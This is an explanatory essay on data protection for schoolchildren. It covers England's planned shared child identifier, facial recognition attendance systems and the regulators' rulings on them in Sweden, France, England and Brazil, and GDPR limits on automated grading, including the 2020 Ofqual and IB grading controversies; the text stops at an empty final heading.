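Lena's pupil number is of little use outside education. In *Pupils*, an answer to Parliament, education minister Gould (2025) explained that other agencies do not recognise it, which the government regards as a risk to children. A teacher may know about a child's bruises, a hospital about two visits and the police about a call to the house, but none of them may see the pattern. The Department for Education's *CWSA Policy Summary Notes* argues that a shared number would make staff more confident that they are discussing the same child and reduce the time they spend chasing information. Practitioners had told the department that they often felt confident about sharing information only when there were serious child protection concerns.

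The identifier does not yet exist in law. The *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* (2026), which became law on 29 April, lets ministers choose one by regulations and decide who must use it. Lucas (2026), in *DfE to test integrating NHS numbers into school systems*, reported in November that the government plans to do this by 2029. The Act separately requires schools, health services, police and others to share information relevant to a child's welfare, unless sharing would do the child more harm than good. Statutory guidance on this duty took effect on 30 September, according to Powell, in *From today 30 September new Information Duty Statutory Guidance comes into force*.

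The likely choice is the NHS number, which the health service uses to identify patients. The department began testing it with Wigan council in April 2025 and now plans to test it in schools' information systems. Paediatricians support the idea, but their professional body also raises the problem of adopted children's medical records (RCPCH, 2026). A child normally gets a new NHS number on adoption, which can break the link with earlier records.

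Before a council or school can use a child's NHS number, it has to find the right one. The Department for Education has published details of its matching software, which sends the child's name, date of birth and other details to an NHS search service. An exact search accepts only identical details. A fuzzy search also finds similar-sounding names, swapped first names and surnames, and old addresses. Each result has a confidence score. By default, staff can use a match scoring 0.95 or above without review, while a score from 0.85 to just under 0.95 counts only as a potential match.

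Two children named Lena Meyer and Lena Maier might be born on the same day in the same town. A fuzzy search treats the two surnames as equivalent, so a wrong postcode on one form could be enough to link one child to the other's number. A false match could put the other child's social care history in a pupil's file, while a missed match could leave out the pupil's own history. The department would have to check a sample of matches by hand to establish the error rate, because a threshold of 0.95 does not mean that 95% of the matches are correct. This kind of matching does not need machine learning, but an AI matching tool would involve the same choice between false and missed matches.

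Critics are more concerned about how successful matching could be used. Jen Persson of the campaign group Defend Digital Me told Schools Week that the infrastructure the government uses to find children for their own good could also be used to find anyone for other purposes. Phillips told Parliament in *Offences against Children* (2025) that the Home Office is already planning for police systems to handle the identifier. The Act requires bodies to record the number only where this is likely to help directly with safeguarding or welfare, which excludes indirect benefits such as studies and audits. But these limits apply only to the duty to record the number. The Act's section on the identifier does not prohibit other uses, so any prohibition would have to come from general data protection law.

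The design of the identifier affects how easily organisations can link records and how much damage a leak could do. In *The number in the clear*, the independent blogger thomaster examined the department's public code and found that its engineers had first proposed a different encrypted identifier for each organisation. Organisations could then have linked their records only through a central service. The engineers later preferred the plain NHS number because it makes linking simpler, although they had noted that it would also increase the damage from a leak. The blogger found no evidence that the police have live access or that a central database of complete records exists.

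The department has not carried out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for the identifier. Parallel Parliament's *Children* reproduces the department's position that it does not need one as long as it does not process the data itself. That may be legally correct, but the department is choosing the design, and local councils and schools will have little power to change it by the time they have to assess the risks.

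### Whether families can refuse a number

Parents in England have no right to refuse the unique pupil number, and the planned identifier would not require their consent either. In India, enrolment is officially voluntary for the APAAR ID, a 12-digit number that links a pupil's academic records throughout education. A school needs a parent's consent to create the ID, which relies on the pupil's Aadhaar, the national identity number.

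In practice, parents are less free to refuse than they seem. Education authorities have pressed schools to enrol all their pupils, and schools have held drives to collect the consent forms. A parent who refuses makes the school's target harder to meet, and under the European standard for consent this pressure would make many of the signatures doubtful. The scheme is voluntary only if pupils without an ID can register for exams, change schools and collect certificates on the same terms as everyone else. England's system gives parents less choice, but it does not ask them to consent to something the school has been ordered to achieve.

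## Absence tracking and facial recognition

The attendance register adds to Lena's record twice a day. In most schools the teacher opens a class list on a laptop and marks each pupil present, late or absent. Office staff then find out why pupils are missing and enter a code for each absence. The software can also text parents if nobody has explained an absence by, say, half past nine.

Patterns of absence are much easier to find in an electronic register than a paper one. Schools in England use codes for illness, religious observance, medical appointments (M), and suspensions and exclusions (E). A single M reveals very little, but an M every third Tuesday suggests regular treatment, and anyone who can sort the register by pupil can find that pattern in seconds. Most teachers need to know only that a pupil is away, so the school can hide the codes from them.

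Absence marks also have consequences outside school, so a wrong mark can do harm, whether a teacher or a camera made it. In Sweden, an upper secondary school must normally tell guardians the same day if a pupil is absent without a valid reason. It must also report such absences to the agency that pays student aid, according to *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), a decision by Datainspektionen, the Swedish data protection authority. In Brazil, some families' welfare payments depend on attendance. Absences are also a common input for software that predicts dropout.

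### How a camera takes the register

A school that wants to take attendance by face starts with one or more enrolment photos of each pupil. According to Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD, 2026), software then finds the face in the photo, adjusts its size and angle, and measures features such as the shape and position of the eyes, nose and mouth. The result is a biometric template, which the school stores with the child's name or pupil number.

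Each day, a camera at the door or the teacher's phone takes a new picture. The software computes a template for every face in it and compares each one with the stored templates. Each comparison produces a similarity score, often the cosine similarity. For two templates *a* and *b*, this is *a·b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖), which is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. If the score reaches a threshold, the software treats the two faces as the same person and marks that pupil present. It marks everyone else on the class list absent.

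Suppose the threshold for a face match is 0.80. If Lena looks towards the camera and scores 0.91, the register shows her as present. If she is bending down to her bag and scores 0.76, it shows her as absent, although she is in the room.

Data protection law still applies if a school deletes the photos and keeps only the templates. In Brazil, the state of Paraná argued that nobody could rebuild a pupil's face from the identifier it stored. The ANPD, the country's data protection authority, replied that such an identifier could still distinguish the pupil, match new pictures of her and link her to other databases. A leaked identifier is also harder to replace than a password, because the pupil cannot change her face.

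### Missed matches and false matches

The system misses a match when it fails to recognise a pupil who is present. It makes a false match when it takes one person for another, which can mark an absent pupil as present. Raising the threshold for a match reduces false matches but causes more missed ones, and lowering it has the opposite effect. Missed matches are more of a nuisance from day to day, but a false match can be more dangerous because the school will not contact the parents of a child who never arrived.

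False matches also become more likely as the software compares each face with more templates. Suppose the software has a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly matching any two people. A visitor's face then has about a 0.03% chance of matching someone in a class of 30, and about a 1% chance in a school of 1,000. A camera that searches only the class list is therefore less likely to misidentify someone than a camera at the gate that searches the whole school.

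Facial recognition software can wrongly mark many pupils absent even if it rarely fails to recognise them. If 1,000 pupils are present at two registrations a day for 190 days, the system has to recognise them 380,000 times a year. A miss rate of 1% gives 3,800 wrong absence marks a year, or an average of 20 every school day.

These errors may not be spread evenly. According to a project document from Skellefteå, a Swedish municipality that tested facial recognition, the camera needed a clear view of every pupil, and headgear or a headscarf could prevent identification. If the system missed 20 of the 1,000 pupils 30% of the time because of what they wear, each of them would get 114 wrong absences a year. Together they would account for 2,280 of the 3,800 errors, and the average miss rate would still be 1%. A school therefore needs to know the error rate for different groups of its own pupils,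 as well as the supplier's average.

The school, or whichever body is the controller, must correct wrong attendance marks, whoever supplied the software. In practice teachers do this, as they are best placed to compare the list with the room before saving it. But checking thirty faces against a list is almost the same as taking the register, so careful checking uses up much of the time the camera was supposed to save.

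Without that check, pupils have to find the errors. In *Blocked in Europe, deployed abroad*, an article for the journalism group Investigate Europe, Schmidt and Coelho (2026) report that a pupil at a school in Paraná saw in her app that she had been marked absent from a class she attended. Her teacher denied marking her absent and said he had relied on the camera. Pupils there can ask the teacher to correct the record if they notice a mistake.

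The same article describes a test of the Paraná system in one public school by researchers at São Paulo State University. The system's average accuracy was 91.1%, while the state's contract required 95%. If all the errors were missed matches, an error rate of 8.9% would mean almost 34,000 wrong absences a year in the school of 1,000 pupils, and meeting the contract's target would still mean 19,000. The check took two minutes on average instead of the promised 30 seconds. Results from one school may not be typical, especially since the internet connection, camera quality and pupils' positions all affected them.

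### The Skellefteå decision

Sweden's first GDPR fine concerned a three-week trial of facial recognition with 22 pupils at Anderstorp upper secondary school, run by Skellefteå municipality's upper secondary education board. The school worked on the system with a private company, Tieto, according to Gaidis in *Case Study of the GDPR Violation by the Skellefteå Municipality School Board*. A camera filmed the pupils as they entered a classroom, and the software compared the images with photos registered in advance. The board took some sensible precautions. It kept the data on an offline computer in a locked cupboard, guardians gave explicit consent, and pupils who did not want to take part stayed on the ordinary register.

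The board mainly wanted to save time. It estimated that the traditional register took ten minutes per lesson and that facial recognition would save the school 17,280 hours a year. If it counted all ten minutes as saved, that figure equals about 104,000 lessons a year and allows no time for correcting the camera's mistakes. The board also argued that manual registers had contained errors and that facial recognition had met its needs better than the other methods it tested.

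Datainspektionen learned of the trial from the media and found breaches of four GDPR articles:

| Article | What the board did wrong |
|---|---|
| 5 (principles) | It collected more data, and intruded more on pupils' privacy, than attendance required |
| 9 (special category data) | It had no valid exception to the ban on using biometric data to identify people |
| 35 (impact assessment) | It did not properly assess the risks to pupils or whether the system was proportionate |
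| 36 (prior consultation) | It did not consult the regulator before starting a high-risk use |

The decision discusses the breach of Article 9 at greatest length. The regulator rejected consent as a justification because pupils depend on the school for their grades, student aid and future prospects. It accepted that consent might be valid for school photographs, but not for attendance, which is a legal duty that the school enforces. The board also argued that the law requires schools to deal with absence. Swedish law lets authorities use special category data for important public interests in some cases, but the regulator held that these provisions did not cover a routine task like taking attendance.

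The board's risk assessment concluded that no special assessment was necessary because guardians had consented, the law supported the trial and the data were secure. The first two reasons were wrong, and the third did not help the board much, because the regulator objected to the collection of the data and did not examine security. The regulator also pointed out that the GDPR has no exemption for pilot projects.

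The fine was SEK 200,000 (about €20,000). IMY's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019) gives the maximum for a Swedish public authority as SEK 10 million (IMY is the regulator's current name). The short trial and the small number of pupils counted in the board's favour. The sensitivity of the data, the pupils' dependence on the school and the board's deliberate conduct counted against it. The board was considering further use of facial recognition, and the regulator warned that this would probably break the law again.

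The Administrative Court of Appeal in Stockholm later rejected an appeal. According to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021), the court agreed that consent could not count as voluntary. The regulator announced the ruling on 24 June 2021.

### Would an alternative or a specific law have saved the trial?

Offering pupils a real alternative to facial recognition may not be enough to avoid Skellefteå's result, because pupils there could already stay on the ordinary register. The decision's rejection of consent may seem strict, since it is hard to see what a pupil would have lost by refusing. However, even valid consent would not have removed the objection under Article 5. The alternative strengthens that objection, because a register that works for the pupils who refuse would presumably work for the others too.

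A specific law on biometric attendance could make more difference, because it could give schools a legal basis that doesn't depend on consent. Datainspektionen accepted that Sweden's Education Act gives schools a legal basis for ordinary attendance records, but it found no explicit legal support for taking attendance with biometric data or in another more intrusive way. Swedish law requires more precise rules for more serious intrusions.

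Such a statute would still have to be proportionate and protect pupils' rights, because Article 9 requires both. Parliament would need a good reason to let schools take a template of every pupil's face when teachers can call out names. The best reason would be evidence that manual registers contain many harmful errors and that cameras make far fewer. The regulator did not compare the two error rates and relied instead on the existence of less intrusive methods. This is the least satisfying part of its reasoning, because a less intrusive method is a fair substitute only if it works about as well. But the board had to show that the camera was necessary, and the results from Paraná give little reason to think that better data would have helped the board's case.

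### School gates in France and a canteen in England

In February 2020 an administrative court in Marseille stopped two planned facial recognition pilots at high schools in Nice and Marseille. The cameras would have been used to control who entered the schools, not to record attendance. According to Schmidt and Coelho, the court found that the regional government had no legal authority to introduce the system and that the pupils' consent was invalid because of the imbalance of power. It also found that the region had not shown that facial recognition was necessary or served a substantial public interest, and that the system was manifestly disproportionate because the schools could use badges instead.

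Facial recognition is easier to justify at a school gate than in a classroom. Pupils can lend or lose a badge, and staff at the entrance of a large school may not know every face, whereas a teacher usually knows her class. The French ruling is in one respect stronger than the Swedish decision, because the court rejected facial recognition even where it had an obvious advantage over badges and staff checks.

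The ICO, the UK regulator, has been more open to the technology, at least for school meals. In March 2023, Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, which has about 1,200 pupils aged 11 to 18, replaced the fingerprint readers in its canteen with facial recognition. ITV's *Chelmer Valley High School used facial recognition tech on pupils illegally* (2024) reports that the school sent parents a letter with a slip to return if they did not want their child to take part. Until November 2023, the school treated everyone who had not opted out as having consented.

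Consent under the GDPR requires a clear action, so silence does not count. The ICO's *Reprimand* (2024) adds that most of the pupils were old enough to decide for themselves, so an opt-out addressed to parents deprived them of that choice. The school had not consulted pupils, parents or its own data protection officer, who would probably have spotted many of the problems. It did not complete a DPIA until November 2023, eight months after the cameras started.

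The ICO limited the formal reprimand to Article 35(1), the duty to carry out a DPIA before starting. It reasoned that a proper assessment would have let the school avoid the later failures. That reasoning is plausible, but the case is a weak precedent on whether a canteen should scan faces at all, because the ICO's reprimand did not find the system disproportionate or order the school to stop using it. The ICO welcomed the school's use of explicit opt-in consent from pupils, and recommended that the school look harder at whether the system was necessary and proportionate, and at the risk of bias.

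ITV quotes the ICO as not wanting the case to "deter other schools from embracing new technologies". Part of the contrast with Sweden is that the UK cases involved lunch payments rather than attendance. A pupil can choose to pay for lunch by card, but the school is legally required to record her attendance whether or not she agrees. The UK cases therefore do not show that consent would work for a register that uses facial recognition.

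### Face scans around the world

Privacy International's *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools*, published on 9 November 2026, collects reported cases from around the world. Nearly 1,000 schools in China and more than 60 institutions in Russia reportedly use the technology. A school district in Texas has installed it at 32 entrances, while New York State has banned it in schools. In Serbia, investigators learned from procurement data that schools had cameras capable of facial recognition. Some systems elsewhere are said to measure pupils' "engagement", which may fall under the EU's ban on emotion recognition in schools.

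The map depends on what journalists, researchers and members of the public discover, so it cannot show how common the technology is. A country with few entries may have few cameras or little public information about them. Privacy International also campaigns on the issue. It made a submission to the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to education, who in November 2024 recommended a ban on facial recognition in educational institutions.

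As of November 2026, the Indian state of Karnataka was still planning to use facial recognition to take attendance in more than 52,000 schools. The system would be linked to a database used to verify who receives free midday meals, presumably to stop schools from claiming meals for absent pupils. Privacy International objects that a child's lunch would depend on a face scan. If the scan fails and the teacher can confirm the pupil by hand, the result is a short delay, but if the teacher cannot override the system, a child could go hungry because of poor light or a new haircut.

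### Paraná

By March 2026, a system that takes attendance by facial recognition had reached more than 1,700 schools in Paraná, a state in southern Brazil. Schools took three enrolment photos of each pupil, and teachers then photographed the whole class with a phone app. Software from the Slovak company Innovatrics compared the faces with the stored templates on a cloud server. SC Media's *Brazil’s data authority orders halt to facial recognition in Paraná schools* (2026) reports 2,136 institutions and about a million pupils, but these figures come from the state's impact assessment of January 2021. The state did not give the regulator current numbers.

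The state's main reason was efficiency. Officials cited an OECD study in which Brazilian teachers spent a third of each lesson on tasks other than teaching. Celepar, the state-owned IT company that ran the project, estimated that each class lost more than 100 hours a year to routine tasks such as attendance. Teachers told Schmidt and Coelho that the camera often took longer than the manual register. In a survey by their union, eight in ten educators considered the camera less effective.

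False absences could cost poor families their payments from Bolsa Família, a welfare programme that requires pupils older than six to attend at least three quarters of their classes. Schmidt and Coelho found no confirmed case of a family losing payments this way. The education department told them that teachers could correct the list, that technical failures did not automatically count as absences and that pupils could opt out. It also said that teachers did not have to use the system.

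The state's own rules were less flexible. In May 2023, the education secretary issued a resolution requiring schools to enrol pupils' faces and teachers to take attendance by facial recognition. It allowed a manual register only if the internet or the technology failed. The department also admitted that an earlier enrolment form had not let parents refuse, but said it had since corrected the form.

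The ANPD found several problems with the legal basis. Brazil's LGPD allows the use of sensitive data without consent only if it is indispensable for one of a few listed purposes. No law required the state to collect pupils' biometric data, only a resolution by the secretary. The ANPD considered an administrative act of this rank insufficient because it let the authority that wanted the data authorize its own data collection. The GDPR requires a public task to have a basis in law for the same reason. The exception for technical failures also weakened the state's case because it showed that teachers could take attendance without the cameras.

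Parents had to sign a consent form even though the state did not rely on consent, which the ANPD considered misleading. The ANPD also found no evidence that anyone had tested the system's accuracy on children or verified that the supplier deleted the photos. The state had not updated its impact assessment since January 2021, more than two years before it made the system compulsory. It also failed to hand over its record of how it processed the data despite repeated requests, and the ANPD treated this as obstruction.

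It is unclear how long the data was stored. Schmidt and Coelho write that the government kept the images for one year, while SC Media mentions concern about up to 14 years of biometric data per pupil. The two figures may refer to different data, such as daily class photos and stored templates.

ANPD's *Despacho Decisório nº 2/2026/SFI* (2026), an order signed on 4 August, immediately suspended the system. The suspension covers every step from taking the photo to comparing faces, including work by contractors, and the state may not resume without the regulator's permission. The state had ten working days to prove it had stopped, and the same period to appeal. In the order, ANPD asks where the templates are, who holds them and how the state has prevented their further use, but does not tell the state to delete them.

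A prosecutor had earlier gone to court to stop the system. In May 2025 a judge refused to order its immediate suspension, finding no concrete evidence of imminent harm and noting that the state might have to pay for another way of taking attendance. The regulator viewed the alternative differently because the state's own rules already provided for a manual register. The court case was still pending in March 2026.

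The suspension is a preventive measure, not a penalty, and the ANPD has sent the file to its sanctions department. Queiroz (2026), in *Paraná pode ser punido pela ANPD em meio à privatização da Celepar*, reported on 3 December that the state could still be punished. Paraná is also privatising Celepar, and Queiroz asks how the government will supervise the company under private owners if it could not show it had control of pupils' data while it owned the company.

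## Automated grading and the right to a human decision

Marks are harder to check than attendance recorded by a camera. A teacher can confirm who is present by looking around the room, but two competent teachers can give the same essay different marks. Marks can also matter more than a day's attendance, since a final grade may decide whether a pupil gets into university. The GDPR gives pupils general rights over their marked work, and Article 22 restricts important decisions that software makes on its own.

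### Exam scripts as personal data

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed the same accounting exam four times. In 2010 he asked the institute that ran it for all the data it held on him. The institute sent 17 documents but not his exam script, and the Irish regulator agreed that scripts were not generally personal data. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU ruled that exam scripts are personal data.

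In Nowak, the EU Court of Justice reasoned that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. Exam answers show what a candidate knows and how they think, examiners collect them to assess the candidate, and the result can affect the candidate's career. For the same reasons, the examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data, as well as the examiner's own. The answers are still personal data if the examiner sees only a candidate number, because the exam body can match the number to a name. So if a school replaces a pupil's name with a number before sending her essay to a marking tool, it is still handling her personal data.

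The case concerned a professional exam and the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR. But the GDPR defines personal data just as broadly, and the court's reasoning applies at least as well to a school essay. The same reasoning should also cover marks and comments that software produces, since they serve the same purpose as a person's and can have the same effects.

Candidates cannot use the right to correct personal data to change their wrong answers. The CJEU pointed out that an exam is meant to show what the candidate knew at the time, and the errors are part of that. A candidate can have the record corrected if the exam body mixed up two scripts, lost some pages or recorded a comment that does not reflect the examiner's assessment. With an AI tool, a likely case for correction is when a teacher raises a mark from 12 to 15 but the student information system keeps the 12. Candidates may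 also be able to have their answers erased once nobody can challenge the result. Data protection law does not give them a right to see the exam questions, because the questions are not their personal data.

### What a marking tool takes in and keeps

A marking tool needs the question, the pupil's answer and some standard to judge it by. Metzger describes a voluntary feedback tool at Duisburg-Essen that splits a student's document into separate answers and puts each one into a prompt with the question, a model answer and the maximum number of points. The teacher chooses whether the answer must cover every element of the model answer, cover a minimum number of them, or just argue the main idea well. The language model returns a comment and a score in steps of half a point, and the tool inserts both into the student's document.

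The program deletes the answers after the session, but the study also used logs of each student's identifier, the exercise number, the points and the order of attempts. These logs are personal data as well. A term of scores and repeated attempts may reveal more about a student than any one answer, so a school should ask a supplier what it logs as well as what happens to the essays. (A teacher who pastes an essay into a public chatbot has probably not asked either question.)

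Deleting data quickly protects privacy but can make a mark harder to challenge. To check why a pupil got 12 out of 20, someone needs the essay, the marking criteria and the tool's original output. The school should keep all three until the deadline for a challenge has passed if the mark counts, though this hardly matters for practice exercises.

### What Article 22 prohibits

Under Article 22, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the CJEU treated this as a prohibition in principle, so the controller must comply even if nobody complains.

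Article 22 applies only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have serious enough effects. The last condition excludes much everyday marking. A score on a spelling exercise hardly affects a pupil's life, but losing a university place because of a final grade clearly does. A test that puts a pupil in a lower maths group is harder to classify. The answer probably depends on how easily the pupil can move up again and whether the lower group limits which exams they can take.

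The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by EU or national law, or is based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least give the person the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must also provide these safeguards, along with measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. Automated decisions may use special category data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

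A state school will have trouble relying on any of the GDPR's exceptions for solely automated decisions. Its pupils usually have no contract with it, and they cannot freely consent to grading because they cannot refuse it. The remaining exception requires a law that authorises the automated decision, and a general duty to assess pupils is probably not specific enough. Under Recital 71, such decisions also "should not concern a child". The recital is not binding, but it is a good reason to read the exceptions narrowly for children.

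Most schools will therefore want a teacher to make the decision, which takes it outside Article 22. Offering a human review to pupils who complain does not have the same effect. Such a review is a safeguard for an automated decision that is already lawful under one of the exceptions, and it does not make an unlawful decision lawful. The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with more permissive rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but kept the right to human intervention.

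### Scores that others rely on

SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, she asked the company for her data. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, since its customers decided whether to sign contracts.

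The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was insufficient. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman would have had no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that it made no difference that bank staff were involved, because they followed the scores so consistently.

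How far this applies to schools is uncertain. SCHUFA and the banks were separate controllers, whereas the supplier of a marking tool is normally the school's processor, so the school is responsible for both the score and its use. The closest parallel is an exam body that uses software to calculate a grade and sends it to a university, which rejects everyone below a B. But it would be odd if a school could avoid Article 22 by having a teacher confirm every score, when confirmation by a bank's staff was not enough. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU accepted the German court's description of how far the banks relied on the score, so the judgment gives little guidance on cases where people follow a score, say, 70% of the time.

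A later case, C-203/22, concerned what a controller must explain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. If the controller claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

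A useful explanation of an automated essay grade might tell a pupil that her spelling did not affect the mark, that she lost three points because she gave no evidence for her second argument, and that two quotations would have raised her mark from 12 to 14. A language model can produce a fluent reason for a mark, but that reason is also generated text and may not describe what actually determined the mark. The school could test the explanation by adding the quotations and grading the essay again with the same tool, and if the mark stays at 12, the explanation was wrong.

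This right to an explanation is clearest for decisions under Article 22. If a teacher really decides the mark, Lena still has the right under the Nowak ruling to see her essay and the comments on it, but she may not be entitled to an explanation of how the software works.

### When a teacher's approval is real review

Suppose a tool proposes marks for 120 essays and a teacher approves them all in twenty minutes. That is ten seconds per essay, which is too little time to read one. The school's records would show that the teacher set every mark, even though the software determined them.

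A real review requires the teacher to read the essay, understand the criteria and have the authority to change the mark. Disagreeing with the tool should also be as easy as agreeing with it. If the software requires a written reason only when the teacher changes a mark, a tired teacher has an incentive to leave the mark unchanged.

The share of marks that teachers change is weak evidence of whether they really review the tool's marks. A teacher who changes only 2% may be approving marks without reading the essays, or the tool may be good. To find out which, the school could have the teacher mark twenty essays before seeing the tool's marks. If the teacher's marks differ from the tool's by a grade or more on five of the twenty, but the teacher changes only 2% of marks when the tool's are shown first, the teacher is deferring to the tool.

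Official advice on such details seems thin. In *AI-Driven Contribution Evaluation and Conflict Resolution*, Slapek, Seyedebrahimi and Yang (2025) describe an AI tool they designed to help university staff settle disputes over who did what in group work. They limited the tool to advisory judgments, but found little guidance on the level at which humans should oversee it. They also cite a study in which a language model gave better feedback than other students did, but was sometimes wrong and consistently gave higher marks. Few pupils complain that their mark is too high, so complaints will not reveal inflated marks.

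Carefully reviewing the software's marks uses up much of the time it was meant to save. A school can save more time by having the teacher set the mark and the software then draft the comments. A poor comment is still a problem, but the teacher has decided the grade.

### England's 2020 exam grades

In March 2020, the government cancelled England's summer exams because of COVID-19. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to arrange grades that reflected what pupils would most likely have achieved. For each subject, schools submitted a grade for every pupil and ranked the pupils within each grade. Ofqual expected many schools to grade generously, so it used a statistical model to bring the grades into line with past results. The method needed no machine learning, but Article 22 covers any automated processing.

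Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out the model in detail. It first calculated what share of a school's pupils should get each grade or better in a subject:

*P* = (1 − *r*)*C* + *r*(*C* + *q* − *p*)

| Letter | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | Share of the school's pupils who got this grade or better in recent years | 20% |
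| *q* | Share predicted for this year's pupils from their earlier results, using national data | 30% |
| *p* | The same prediction for the school's pupils in those recent years | 25% |
| *r* | Share of pupils whose earlier results are known, this year or in the past, whichever is lower | 0.8 |
| *P* | Share of this year's pupils who should get this grade or better | 24% |

For A levels, the exams that most pupils take at 18, the earlier results were average scores in GCSEs, which they take at 16. In the example, this year's pupils had better GCSEs than their predecessors, so the national data predict five percentage points more of them at this grade. Only 80% of pupils have known GCSE results, so the model applies only 80% of that difference:

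0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × (20% + 30% − 25%) = 4% + 20% = 24%

The formula simplifies to *P* = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*), the school's past result plus a partial correction for how strong this year's pupils are. It does not include the grades teachers submitted.

The rankings then determined which pupils got which grade. If the grade in the example is an A and the class has 25 pupils, 24% is six pupils, so the top six in the ranking got an A or better. If the teacher had given nine pupils an A, those ranked seventh to ninth dropped to a B or lower. A last step adjusted the grade boundaries nationally, which could change the grades of pupils close to a boundary. In Ofqual's own worked example, nobody in a class of 35 had sat the exam, and the model predicted that 96.9% would pass. That rounds to 34 pupils, so the pupil ranked last failed.

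### Small classes and lowered grades

This method makes little sense for a class of three, where one unusual pupil can change the school's results by 33 percentage points. Ofqual's *Fairness in awarding* (2020) acknowledged that any statistical model is unreliable with very small numbers. The regulator therefore measured class size by the harmonic mean of the number of pupils this year and the number in the past data, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two. If the mean was below 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the model alone set the distribution. Between those values, Ofqual combined the teachers' grades with the model's results. A school with 6 pupils this year and 30 in the past data has a harmonic mean of 10, so the teachers' grades and the model counted equally.

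Pupils in small classes benefited because teachers' grades were generally higher. The share of pupils with an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction in Latin, where 72% of schools had small groups, and 0.4 points above it in maths, where 9% of schools did. Ofqual had expected such a gap. It could have marked down pupils in larger classes to keep the national totals steady, but decided this would be worse.

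Teachers had given an A or A\* to 37.7% of A-level entries, compared with 25.2% of exam results in 2019. The model cut this to about 27.6%. With 718,276 entries, that is a net loss of roughly 72,000 grades of A or A\*. Many more grades were lowered in total, because many pupils fell from B to C or from C to D. If results at the other grades also ended about 2.4 percentage points above 2019, the teachers' grades exceeded the final ones by about 37 grade steps per 100 entries. Most reductions were probably of a single grade, which would mean that nearly four in ten grades fell.

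Pupils and teachers protested, and within days of the A-level results Ofqual and the government dropped the model's grades. Pupils received the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated one, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records. Protesters objected mainly to how the model treated individuals. A pupil could lose a grade because of how other pupils at her school had done in earlier years, and no examiner had read anything she had written.

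The reversal raised the share of A and A\* grades to 38.1%, an increase that Ofqual's *Grading GCSEs, AS and A levels in 2021* calls unprecedented. It also put pupils with strict teachers at a disadvantage to those with generous ones. Ofqual had introduced the model to prevent this, and its critics had no good alternative that was fair between schools.

### Was it an automated decision?

Ofqual argued that the process involved no automated decision because teachers and exam board staff took part in it. This argument has some force, since the ranking was a human judgment about each pupil and the model could not have given anyone a grade without it. Critics replied that ranking pupils is not the same as grading them.

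For large classes, the critics have the better argument. A teacher could rank Lena seventh, but the formula limited the A grades to six pupils, and nobody then checked whether her work deserved one too. Moving her up would only have pushed another pupil down. Although people supplied some of the information, the software set the cutoff that determined her grade. The SCHUFA ruling, three years later, supports this reading because its test is what determines the outcome. In groups below the threshold of 5, teachers' grades stood, so Article 22 would not have applied. Ofqual dropped the model before any court decided the question.

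### The Norwegian action on International Baccalaureate grades

The International Baccalaureate (IB), whose diploma is taught in more than 150 countries, also cancelled its exams in 2020. It calculated grades from coursework, teachers' predictions and "school context", meaning past results at the same school. Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities* reports that the IB insisted its model was not an algorithm and declined to publish it. Unlike in England, external examiners had marked the coursework, so the grades drew on at least some of each pupil's own work.

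In August 2020 the Norwegian data protection authority drafted an order requiring the IB to redo the grades. O'Hare and Amparbeng explain in *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures* that the authority's case rested on fairness, transparency and accuracy. It considered the grades unfair because a strong pupil at a school with weak past results would get a lower grade than the same pupil elsewhere, and inaccurate because school context might not reflect a pupil's own ability. They were not transparent because the IB had not disclosed how much each factor counted. In the University of Bergen's *Invitation to guest lecture with Tobias Judin*, Judin, of the authority, described students as "confined to a particular segment" by their school's history.

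This approach does not depend on whether a person took part in the decision, because the principles of Article 5 apply to every use of personal data. The IB could not have avoided them by having teachers approve the grades. The accuracy argument also fits the Nowak ruling, under which accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. If a grade is supposed to show what one pupil can do, other pupils' results are poor evidence of it.

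However, using a school's history can make predictions more accurate on average. Ofqual chose its model partly because it predicted past results more accurately than the alternatives, and estimated that it was about as reliable as normal marking if the teachers' rankings were correct. Even a model that predicts a school's results well may be wrong about the best pupil that school has had in years. Accuracy across a group is enough for planning university places, but a certificate describes one pupil, so the Norwegian authority's standard seems right for grades.

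The IB had until 21 August to respond to the draft. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020), the IB then adjusted the results and promised that no student would receive a lower grade than before. Some pupils therefore got better grades, but the draft did not establish a binding rule on school context. O'Hare and Amparbeng overstate the draft's effect when they write that the IB could no longer use the model for Norwegian students.

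### A recent tool and current guidance

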